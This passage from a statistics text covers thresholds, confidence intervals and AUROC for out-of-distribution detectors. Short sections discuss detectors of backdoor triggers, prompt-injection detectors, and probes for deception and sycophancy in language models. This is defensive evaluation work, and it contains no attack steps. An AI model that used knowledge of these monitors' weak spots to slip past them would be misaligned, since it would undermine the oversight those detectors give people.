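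These experiments fixed the OOD share of every batch, but in a real stream the share varies by chance, and it varies more in small batches. Suppose each input independently has a 20% chance of being OOD. The number of OOD inputs in a batch then has a binomial distribution, and in batches of ten the share has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. About 11% of these batches contain no OOD input, and 12% contain four or more. In batches of 64, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, and fewer than one batch in a thousand has an OOD share of 40% or more.

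This matters most for methods that sort each batch separately. UniEnt fits two groups to the values in a batch and treats one group as OOD. In a batch of ten with no OOD inputs, the group treated as OOD is likely to consist of the hardest ID pictures, such as vans in thick fog, and the method then trains the network to be less certain about them. If five of the ten inputs are deer, they supply half the values used to re-estimate feature averages, so the correction meant for fog also partly adjusts for the deer.

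Deer also tend to come in groups, which makes the share vary more than the binomial distribution predicts. A detector can reduce the problem by sorting inputs with a boundary estimated from many earlier batches instead of the current one. That protects it from an unusual batch, but it does not help with the first few batches of a stream, or when there are only 30 pictures in total.

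## Setting a detector's threshold from few samples

Most operators set a detector's threshold in advance from a calibration set of ID inputs, rather than having the detector learn it from the inputs it receives in use. Suppose the roadside operator wants to flag at most 5% of ordinary vehicles, scores 100 new pictures of vehicles and sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score. Another 100 pictures would give a slightly different threshold, so the false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs that the detector flags in use, depends on which pictures were in the calibration set.

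### How much the false-alarm rate varies

For any score s, let F(s) be the share of all ID inputs that score below s. If s is the score of a random ID input, F(s) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a tenth of the inputs fall in the lowest tenth, and so on. A threshold at the k-th lowest of n calibration scores therefore has a false-alarm rate equal to the k-th smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1. That number follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1) and variance

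k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The result is exact for independent scores from a continuous distribution, whatever the detector. For thresholds meant to give at most 5%, it gives:

| Calibration pictures | Threshold | Average rate | Standard deviation | Range covering 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 5.0% | 4.8 points | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 30 | Lowest score | 3.2% | 3.1 points | 0.2% to 9.5% |
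| 100 | 5th lowest | 4.95% | 2.1 points | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 5.0% | 0.7 points | 3.9% to 6.2% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images, used each to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on the other 520,000 or so images. The 53 rates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution. The result is no longer exact when scores tie, but according to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), ties can only make the error rate lower than the Beta distribution predicts.

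The precision of the rate depends mainly on k, the number of calibration scores at or below the threshold. The rate's standard deviation is roughly 1/√k of the rate itself, or 45% when k is 5. A 1% threshold needs about 500 pictures to match the relative precision of a 5% threshold set from 100. Even with 1,600 pictures, a threshold meant to give a rate of 1% has about a 3% chance of giving more than 1.5%.

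### Conformal p-values

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn scores into decisions with a guaranteed error rate, using only the ranks of the scores. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply it to detectors. They give each new input the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or below the new score)/(n + 1),

and the detector flags the input if p is at most α. As with CALD's losses, the score of a new ID input is equally likely to take any rank, so the probability of a false alarm is at most α. With 100 pictures and α at 5%, this is the same rule as putting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

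With n calibration pictures, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector needs at least 19 pictures to flag anything at the 5% level. With 18, the smallest p-value is 5.3%, and the detector can't flag even a deer that scores far below every vehicle. From 19 to 38 pictures, the threshold stays at the lowest calibration score, and the average false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 2.6%. With 39, the threshold can move up to the second-lowest score.

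### A guarantee for the calibration set in hand

The conformal guarantee of a false-alarm rate of at most 5% holds on average over calibration sets. When each set has 100 pictures, 44% of sets give a rate above 5%, and about 2% give a rate above 10%. Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys one expensive dataset and builds one detector from it. The guarantee applies to the average over many such companies, so the company can infer little from it about its own detector. If the detector's threshold is too high, the company will get too many false alarms until it changes the threshold.

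Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed how to get a guarantee for a single set. The false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if fewer than k of the n calibration scores fall in the lowest 5% of the ID distribution. The number that fall there is binomial, so the operator can choose the largest k for which

P(Binomial(n, 0.05) ≤ k − 1) ≤ δ,

where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky set. For k = 1 the left side is 0.95ⁿ, so a δ of 10% takes at least 45 pictures and a δ of 5% takes 59. Vovk also gives a simpler formula based on a looser inequality, but it would demand more than 460 pictures for a δ of 10%, so the binomial version is worth the extra computation when samples are few.

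The stronger guarantee makes the detector less sensitive. With 100 pictures and a δ of 10%, the threshold drops from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest, which lowers the average false-alarm rate to 2.0%. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a detector that misses half the OOD inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate misses about two thirds at 2%. With 1,000 pictures the detector loses much less sensitivity, because the threshold moves only from the 50th-lowest score to the 41st.

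Vovk's calculation assumes that the operator fixes k before looking at the scores. An operator who picks the threshold after seeing them needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, which Bates and colleagues provide. For a threshold at the 25th-lowest of 1,000 scores, their bound limits the false-alarm rate to 3.8% with 90% confidence. If the operator had chosen that threshold in advance, the limit would be just over 3%.

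Sharing one calibration set also makes the p-values of different inputs dependent, which can invalidate a test on a whole batch. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any outliers. Bates and colleagues calculate that, without their correction, the test raises a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5% when there are three times as many new inputs as calibration inputs and both numbers are large.

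Checking the threshold on new pictures adds another random error. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the calibration set determines the true rate, and the test set adds noise to its measurement. If the operator calibrates on 100 vehicles and tests on another 100, the measured false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.1 from the threshold alone.

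### Threshold error in FPR95

FPR95 has the same problem, since the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs comes from a finite ID sample. Let f and g be the densities of ID and OOD scores at the threshold. A threshold that accepts one percentage point too many ID inputs is too low by about 0.01/f, so it accepts about g/f points too many OOD inputs. If p is the true FPR95, and the test set has m OOD inputs and n ID inputs, the variance of the measured FPR95 is about

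p(1 − p)/m + (g/f)² × 0.0475/n,

where 0.0475 is 0.05 × 0.95. This is a special case of a result for ROC curves that Rufibach (2011) states in *A smooth ROC curve estimator based on log-concave density estimates*, building on work by Hsieh and Turnbull from 1996. Li and Yu (2026), in *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves*, derive the same two sources of error for randomised experiments, in which the control group sets the threshold.

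Suppose ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the true FPR95 is 50%. The threshold is then at the peak of the OOD distribution but in the tail of the ID distribution, so the ratio of OOD to ID density there, g/f, is 3.9. If the threshold is set from 200 ID inputs, the true share of ID inputs it accepts has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. A threshold that accepts 93.5% of ID inputs instead of 95% accepts 45% of OOD inputs, and one that accepts 96.5% accepts 57%. Setting the threshold therefore contributes about 6 points of standard error to FPR95, while measuring the rate on 655 OOD inputs contributes only 2. Reducing the threshold's contribution to 2 points would take about 1,900 ID inputs.

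For these distributions, the error is largest when the true FPR95 is 50%, because g is highest there. At a true FPR95 of 5%, g/f is 1, and using 200 ID inputs adds an error of only 1.5 points, though that is still large relative to 5%.

Rozumnyi and colleagues treat the ID threshold as fixed, so their error formula for Fi-ImageNet-1k has no threshold term. This is safe with 48,365 ID images, since the threshold would add only 0.4 points in the normal example. It would not be safe for FPR95_OOD, where the threshold would come from the 655 OOD images. In the same example, the standard error would rise from 2.0 to 3.3 points on the same images.

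The ratio g/f is hard to estimate from a small test set. Only about ten of 200 ID scores lie below the threshold, too few to estimate the density there well, and Li and Yu warn that such estimates become unreliable far out in the tail. Novello and colleagues avoid estimating densities. They treat OOD inputs as the positives, replace the measured false-alarm rate at each threshold with an upper bound that holds with high probability, and recalculate AUROC and FPR95 from those bounds. The results are deliberately pessimistic, which suits a safety certificate better than a ranking of detectors.

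### Thresholds from 16 to 128 samples in DetectViT

*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports good detection with very small calibration sets. The detector looks for images with a backdoor trigger, a pattern that makes a tampered model give the attacker's chosen answer. It computes two scores from the model's attention heads, which each weight the regions of an image differently. One score rises when the heads all concentrate on the same region, and the other rises when some heads concentrate much more narrowly than others. The detector flags an image if either score exceeds its threshold.

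Each threshold is the mean of the clean calibration scores plus three standard deviations, rather than a quantile. If clean scores are normally distributed, fewer than 0.15% of them exceed it. A conformal threshold would need at least 666 samples for a 0.15% false-alarm rate. Assuming a normal distribution lets Huang and colleagues use far fewer, but the false-alarm rate then depends on a part of the tail where there may be no calibration samples.

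The estimated threshold still varies from sample to sample. For M normally distributed scores, its standard error is about √(5.5/M) standard deviations, or 0.6 for 16 samples and 0.2 for 128. A threshold set 0.6 standard deviations too low gives a false-alarm rate of 0.8%, which is about six times the intended rate but less than one percentage point above it.

Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration with ten random seeds at each sample size. They found that detection and false-alarm rates varied noticeably with 16 samples, and describe the variation as negligible by 32 or 64. The wide gap between the scores of clean and backdoored images makes stable rates much easier to achieve, because few images score close to the threshold and moving it slightly changes few decisions. In the BadCLIP attack, the average score for agreement between heads peaked at 0.998 for backdoored images and 0.878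 for clean ones. When the 99th percentile of the 128 calibration scores replaced the three-standard-deviation rule, the detector still caught every backdoored image in this attack, and false alarms rose only from 0.17% to 0.52%. A detector with an FPR95 of 50% has no such gap, so these results don't show that 64 samples would be enough for it.

Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that the threshold gives the intended rate. Two scores, each limited to 0.15% false alarms, should together give at most 0.3%. With 128 calibration images, the false-alarm rates for the four attacks in the main tests were 0.17%, 1.58%, 3.00% and 5.94%.

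### When the calibration data differ from the data in use

Those 128 images came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, while the test images came from other datasets. The 5.94% was for an attack called TrojViT, for which the head-agreement score alone flagged 4.22% of clean images. Fewer than 1% of the clean test images had scores more than three standard deviations from their own mean, so the shape of the distribution explains little of the excess. Most of the excess probably comes from calibrating on a different kind of photograph.

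Huang and colleagues tried seven calibration sources, and false-alarm rates ranged from 0.16% to 20.33%. These are the rates for four of the sources with 64 and 128 images:

| Calibration source | TrojViT | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (wildlife) | 13.8%, 5.9% | 1.1%, 0.2% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 20.3%, 11.8% | 7.5%, 8.5% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 8.6%, 6.5% | 5.5%, 6.3% |
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 7.6%, 3.7% | 7.1%, 5.6% |

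Doubling the sample usually lowered the rate but raised it in three of the 28 combinations of source and attack. The drop from 13.8% to 5.9% on TrojViT is hard to reconcile with negligible variation at 64 samples, so a single calibration set of that size may be less reliable than the ten-seed results suggest.

More calibration data reduce only the chance error. Suppose the operator sets a 5% threshold from clear-day pictures, and fog then lowers every vehicle's score by half a standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the false-alarm rate in fog is 12.6%, even with an unlimited number of clear-day pictures. A threshold at the lowest score of 30 foggy pictures gives an average false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Its rate typically differs from 5% by 3.6 points, compared with 7.6 for the clear-day threshold. The 30 foggy pictures are therefore the better choice, provided they are independent.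 *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the Beta distribution may not hold when samples are dependent or their distribution shifts.

When fog comes and goes, a single threshold can flag an average of 5% of vehicles overall while flagging many of those seen in fog and hardly any seen in clear weather. Vovk's remedy is to compare each new input only with calibration inputs from the same category, but each category then needs 19 calibration samples of its own for a 5% level. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, point out that dividing even a large dataset this way can leave very few calibration samples per group.

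Adapting the classifier can also make an old threshold invalid, because it changes the scores that pictures get. The operator then has to calibrate again, on pictures not used for adaptation. Training on a picture tends to make the network more confident about it, so a threshold based on the adaptation pictures would be too high for new ones and cause extra false alarms. With 30 foggy pictures, all of them vehicles, the operator would have to keep 19 for a 5% threshold, leaving at most 11 for adaptation.

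## Measuring a detector's error rates and AUROC on few labelled examples

After setting a threshold, the operator can test the detector on new labelled pictures. Suppose it flags 19 of 20 pictures of deer, tractors and other OOD objects, a detection rate of 95%. Another 20 pictures might have given 17 detections, or 20, so the rate needs an interval. The interval that most people learn first works badly for rates this close to 100%. (From here on, the positives are the inputs that a detector should flag, and a false alarm is a negative that it flags.)

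### Intervals for a rate

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The share that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage. The usual procedure treats the measured rate as normally distributed and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of it. For a measured rate of 19 out of 20, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/20), or 4.9 percentage points, and the interval runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%. For 20 out of 20, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to just 100%.

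The formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the measured rate. When that rate happens to come out closer to 0 or 1 than the true rate is, the standard error comes out too small as well. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate rate p would have. It keeps every p that lies within z = 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured rate p̂. Solving for p gives the limits

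(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n).

For 19 of 20, z²/n is 0.192, so the centre is 1.046/1.192 = 0.878 and the half-width is 0.135/1.192 = 0.114. The interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For 19 detections in 20, its lower limit is the detection rate p at which 19 or more detections would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰ = 0.025 gives 75.1%. The upper limit is the rate at which 19 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Solving 1 − p²⁰ = 0.025 gives 99.9%.

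Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations of language models, with 3 to 100 questions each. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals based on that approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated rates, also contained the true rate less often than intended. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before seeing the data. After 19 successes and one failure, the Bayesian method gives a Beta(20, 2) distribution for the true rate. They advise against Clopper–Pearson because its intervals are wider than necessary.

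Their main simulation drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, so it included many middling rates, for which the normal approximation works well. Good detectors have rates near the ends. The last column of this table gives the exact coverage for 20 pictures when the true detection rate is 95%:

| Method | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% | 64% |
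| Bootstrap | 85% to 100% | 100% to 100% | 64% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% | 92% |
| Bayesian | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% | 98% |

The first two methods do badly because 36% of samples contain no miss, and for those samples their intervals contain only 100%. Wilson is a sensible default for reporting a result. Clopper–Pearson is better for a safety claim because its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate.

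### When the detector makes no errors

If the true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of no false alarm on n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.00. This is the rule of three. With 30 vehicles and no false alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be 9.5%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 negatives without a single false alarm. (The limit is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be about 3.7/n.)

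With one false alarm, the limit rises to about 4.74/n, so supporting the same claim takes about 4,740 negatives. The operator has to choose the sample size in advance, because adding vehicles after a false alarm gives the detector a second chance to pass. If the operator tests 3,000 vehicles and adds another 1,740 only if there is exactly one false alarm, a detector whose true rate is 0.1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

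### The standard error of an AUROC

An AUROC is a share of pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. Ten positives and 190 negatives make 1,900 pairs, and a single positive with an unusually low score affects 190 of them. Hanley and McNeil published the standard correction for this overlap in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)]/(n₁n₀).

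Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as A/(2 − A) and 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions.

At an AUROC of 0.85, Q₁ − A² is 0.0166 and Q₂ − A² is 0.0586. The standard error is 0.028 with 100 positives and 100 negatives, but 0.077 with 10 positives and 190 negatives, almost three times as large for the same 200 labels. Adding more negatives to the 10 positives would hardly help, because the squared standard error approaches (Q₂ − A²)/n₁ as n₀ grows, which still gives a standard error of 0.077.

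The approximation gives a different result if the class sizes are swapped, even though the AUROC treats both classes alike. With 190 positives and 10 negatives, it gives a standard error of 0.045, whereas normally distributed scores with equal spread would give 0.061 whichever class is larger. With a very uneven split, the formula is good enough for planning a test but not for reporting its results.

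### DeLong's method and the bootstrap

DeLong's method replaces the assumed distribution with the observed scores. In the table of ten roadside pictures, where the AUROC was 0.875, it works as follows:

1. For each ID picture, find the share of OOD pictures that score lower. The shares are 1 for four pictures, 0.75 for the lorry in fog and 0.5 for the van in thick fog.
2. For each OOD picture, find the share of ID pictures that score higher. The shares are 0.67 for the cart, 0.83 for the tractor, and 1 for the deer and the bag. Both lists average 0.875.
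3. Divide the sample variance of each list by its length and add the results: 0.0438/6 + 0.0255/4 = 0.0137.

The square root is 0.117, close to the Hanley–McNeil values of 0.116 or 0.129, depending on which class counts as positive. A normal interval would run from 0.65 to 1.10, but AUROC can't exceed 1. Calculating the interval on the scale ln(A/(1 − A)) and converting back avoids this and gives 0.46 to 0.98. That range includes 0.5, so we can't rule out from these ten pictures that the detector scores at random.

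A stratified bootstrap repeatedly resamples the positives and negatives separately, recalculates the AUROC each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. Resampling the classes separately keeps the number of examples in each class fixed. With five positives among 200 examples, ordinary resampling would draw no positives about 0.6% of the time, leaving the AUROC undefined.

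In simulations of ordinary cases, confidence intervals for AUROC contain the true value somewhat less often than they should. In *Evaluation of Risk Prediction with Hierarchical Data*, a study of grouped medical data, 95% DeLong intervals contained the true AUROC 93.8% of the time on average. Bootstrap intervals based on 100 resamples contained it 93.5% of the time in the one setting tested, 20 families of two people. Coverage can be much worse when the true AUROC is near 1.

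### Samples that separate perfectly

If every positive scores above every negative, DeLong's method, the bootstrap and the Hanley–McNeil formula all give an AUROC of 1 with no uncertainty. The shares in DeLong's method are all 1, so their variance is zero. Every bootstrap resample is also perfectly separated, and the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a variance of zero.

A detector can easily separate the positives from the negatives perfectly by chance in a small test. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes and the true AUROC is 0.95, this will happen about 18% of the time with ten positives and ten negatives, so the coverage of these methods can't exceed 82%.

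In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained probes to detect deception. Probes are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input. On a test set of about 60 honest and 60 deceptive examples, similar to the training data, three of five probes had an AUROC of 1.000, with a bootstrap interval from 1.00 to 1.00.

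A version of the rule of three gives a more useful limit. Matching each example in the smaller class with a different example from the larger one makes m separate pairs. If the examples are independent, all m pairs are in the right order with probability Aᵐ, so the probability of perfect separation is at most Aᵐ. When separation is perfect, the 95% lower limit for the AUROC is therefore 0.05^(1/m), or about 1 − 3/m. This is 0.95 for 60 pairs, but only 0.47 for six ID and four OOD pictures. The limit holds for any distribution of scores, so it is usually cautious.

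Near-perfect separation also makes an AUROC's uncertainty hard to estimate. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tests detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model ignore its instructions. Shire and Kim give no bootstrap intervals for AUROCs near 1 because they consider the bootstrap unreliable there. Their best detector scored 0.9983 on 2,070 attacks and 1,848 benign prompts, which means it put about 6,500 of the 3.8 million attack-benign pairs in the wrong order. Three benign prompts with scores above every attack would account for 6,210 of those pairs, so the error measured in a resample can depend on whether it includes those three prompts.

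Shire and Kim instead report the spread over five training runs, which is 0.0004. This spread measures how much retraining changes the result, but not the error from a finite test set, which is about 0.0006 by the Hanley–McNeil formula.

The same detector's false-alarm rate on difficult benign prompts varied more with retraining than with the choice of test prompts. The rate was 31.4% on 872 prompts from public collections, with a bootstrap interval from 28.8% to 34.2%, which implies a standard error of 1.4 points. The standard deviation between training runs was 5.3 points, so a single training run can produce a detector whose rate lies well outside the interval.

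### Hallucination detectors on small test sets

Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested four hallucination detectors on two small language models compressed to run on phones and laptops. Each model answered 200 trivia questions. By the automatic labels, one model got 12 right and the other only five, so every AUROC depends on 12 or five correct answers. The intervals come from a stratified bootstrap:

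| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B (12 correct) | Qwen2.5-3B (5 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573 to 0.838) | 0.887 (0.815 to 0.946) |
| Word overlap | 0.836 (0.746 to 0.908) | 0.873 (0.767 to 0.965) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499 to 0.859) | 0.892 (0.798 to 0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543 to 0.883) | 0.856 (0.720 to 0.960) |

The first detector uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other three compare the answer with five more samples or measure how much the samples differ in meaning.

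Three of the four intervals are narrower for Qwen than for Llama, although Qwen has fewer than half as many correct answers. Qwen's higher AUROCs explain some of this, but the bootstrap also only resamples the same five scores, so it can't show how much another five might differ. The interval for token margin is probably too narrow, since it implies a standard error of 0.033, while the Hanley–McNeil formula gives 0.048 or 0.098, depending on which class counts as positive.

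Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking of the detectors inverts from one model to the other. The evidence for this is thin, since the four Qwen results lie within 0.036 of each other. With four detectors, one random ordering in six would disagree with the first ranking at least as strongly. (A proper comparison has to allow for the detectors having answered the same questions.)

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports intervals over a wider range of test-set sizes, also using Llama-3.2-3B and a stratified bootstrap. MIND is a classifier trained on the model's internal states, and in self-evaluation the model judges its own answer.

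| Test set | Examples | MIND | Self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 33 | 0.678 (0.448 to 0.865) | 0.867 (0.726 to 0.970) |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 140 | 0.797 (0.694 to 0.886) | 0.797 (0.696 to 0.889) |
| XSum (summaries) | 200 | 0.594 (0.517 to 0.670) | 0.593 (0.510 to 0.670) |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 996 | 0.766 (0.727 to 0.801) | 0.749 (0.711 to 0.785) |
| TriviaQA (questions) | 1,964 | 0.860 (0.846 to 0.876) | 0.762 (0.741 to 0.782) |
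| HaluEval-QA (questions) | 1,966 | 0.866 (0.840 to 0.890) | 0.745 (0.713 to 0.778) |

The last two test sets, TriviaQA and HaluEval-QA, are almost the same size, and MIND's AUROC is almost the same on both. Yet the AUROC's interval is 0.030 wide on TriviaQA and 0.050 wide on HaluEval-QA, probably because HaluEval-QA has a smaller minority class.

On HumanEval, every AUROC is a whole or half multiple of 1/230, which fits a test set with 10 examples in one class and 23 in the other. A test set this small may also inflate the AUROCs, because Li and colleagues use the full set to fix the direction of each detector's score. None of their AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that they choose whichever direction gives the higher value. With n₁ and n₀ examples in the two classes, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of √((n₁ + n₀ + 1)/(12n₁n₀)), or 0.11 for 10 and 23 examples. Choosing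 the better direction would raise its average AUROC from 0.5 to 0.59, compared with 0.51 for 1,000 examples in each class.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to rank individual neurons as detectors of medical hallucinations. The inflation matters more here, because picking the best of thousands of neurons favours those that scored well by chance. Choosing the direction on separate data avoids the bias.

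The OpenHalDet intervals also leave out variation from the steps before the final scoring. Li and colleagues point out that they did not regenerate the answers, relabel them or retrain the detectors for each resample. For HumanEval, the trained detectors learned from only about 100 examples, so another training set could change their AUROCs considerably.

### Detection at low false-alarm rates

The AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Operators rarely use a threshold with a false-alarm rate above a few percent, yet the range below 1% has only a hundredth of the weight in that average. If 1% of negatives score above every positive and the rest score below every positive, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector finds no positives at false-alarm rates below 1%.

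Bajwa and Poesio report both measures. Their probes look for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), conversations with high stakes, and deception. These are results on data unlike the training data:

| Task | Probe | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Difference of means, last token | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Sycophancy | Learned token weights | 0.861 | 5.0% |
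| Sycophancy | Difference of means, all tokens | 0.802 | 1.8% |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.774 | 5.1% |
| High stakes | Learned token weights | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Deception in role-play | Logistic regression, all tokens | 0.706 | 7.8% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the third probe catches barely more than random flagging would, though its AUROC of 0.802 alone would make it look useful. If the scores for positives and negatives were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would give a detection rate of 13%, so some negatives must have unusually high scores. These may be replies that agree with a user who is right, which read just like sycophantic ones. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether they are.

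Measuring a detection rate at a low false-alarm rate takes many negatives. With 200 negatives, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the two that score highest. If the threshold is set at the second-highest score, its true false-alarm rate lies between 0.18% and 2.4% in 90% of samples. For normally distributed scores and an AUROC of 0.85, the true detection rate is 19% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but ranges from 7% to 30% across that interval. Labelling more positives doesn't reduce this error. Bajwa and Poesio leave out the detection rate when there are fewer than 100 negatives. That is a bare minimum, because with 100 the threshold depends on a single example, and in their sycophancy results it depends on five.

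A partial AUROC, which averages the detection rate over low false-alarm rates only, depends less on one threshold. Shire and Kim report that below a 10% false-alarm rate, their second-best detector has a higher partial AUROC than the best one, 0.937 against 0.850. But they also report that the best detector catches 98.4% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its average from 0 to 10% must then be at least 0.886, not 0.850, so the two results can't both describe the same data, and the reversal is doubtful.

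### Rare positives

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are positive. If a share π of inputs are positive, and the detector has a detection rate t and a false-alarm rate f, precision is

πt/(πt + (1 − π)f).

Precision depends on π, but the AUROC, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate do not. Shire and Kim calculate that their best detector's precision falls from 89.3% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in 1,000 is. Those figures correspond to a detection rate of about 98% and a false-alarm rate of about 1.3%. Among 100,000 prompts with 100 attacks, the detector would catch about 98 attacks and wrongly flag about 1,300 other prompts.

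A small balanced test is a poor guide to precision in such a stream. Suppose a detector makes no mistakes on 200 attacks and 200 benign prompts. Its measured precision is 100%, but its false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, its precision in use could then be as low as 6%. For at least half of its alarms to be genuine, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.1%, and showing that again requires 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms.

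### Several examples from one source

All these intervals assume independent examples. If each source, such as a question template, supplies m examples with a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of an average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. The same factor applied earlier to tokens from the same answer.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a language model on school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. The model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Intervals that ignored the templates stayed about as wide, so their coverage fell from 99% to 51%. With ten problems per template and a correlation ρ of 0.74 between problems from the same template, the design effect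 is 7.7, so the 100 problems carry as much information as 13 independent ones.

The same happens with AUROCs. In simulations for a veterinary blood test, *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* found that when animals differed strongly, a bootstrap that ignored repeated measurements of the same animal gave 95% intervals that contained the true AUROC only 63% to 82% of the time.

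The usual remedy is to resample whole sources instead of single examples, but this needs enough sources. In Qiu's tests, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with ten templates. On a set of 40 programming tasks, they contained it 53% of the time when the tasks came from two software projects and 0% when they came from one, because every resample was then identical. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on Miller's clustered standard errors also have poor coverage in small samples, and proposed a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

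Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on other questions and multiplies the ordinary standard error by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on one attempt per problem, but only to 76% for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts with ten templates. An operator without earlier results can still be cautious by counting sources instead of individual examples. If 3,000 frames of 100 vehicles produce no false alarms, counting vehicles gives an upper limit of about 3% on the false-alarm rate, while counting frames would give 0.1%.

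### Wrong labels

Label errors usually pull an AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose that a share a of the examples labelled positive are really negative, that a share b of those labelled negative are really positive, and that mislabelled examples score like others of their true class. The measured AUROC is then, on average,

0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b).

Labelling errors in the smaller class matter most. If one of the five Qwen answers labelled correct were actually wrong, b would be 0.2, and a true AUROC of 0.89 would be measured as about 0.81. If five of the 195 answers labelled wrong were actually correct, the measured AUROC would fall only to 0.88.

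Mittal and Mittal found a labeller that was much worse than this. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the labeller judged answers by their word overlap with multiple-choice options. It marked about 60% as correct, where they expected less than 30%, and all four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. They attribute these low AUROCs to the labeller rather than the detectors, which had reached 0.69 to 0.89 on the trivia questions.

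That is probably only part of the explanation. Li and colleagues had another language model label Llama-3.2-3B's answers to TruthfulQA. With those labels, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.544, compared with 0.513 in the audit. SelfCheckGPT had 0.663, compared with 0.590, and lexical similarity had 0.618, compared with 0.462 for the audit's similar word-overlap detector. These results are better than the audit's, but the detectors were still weaker than on trivia.

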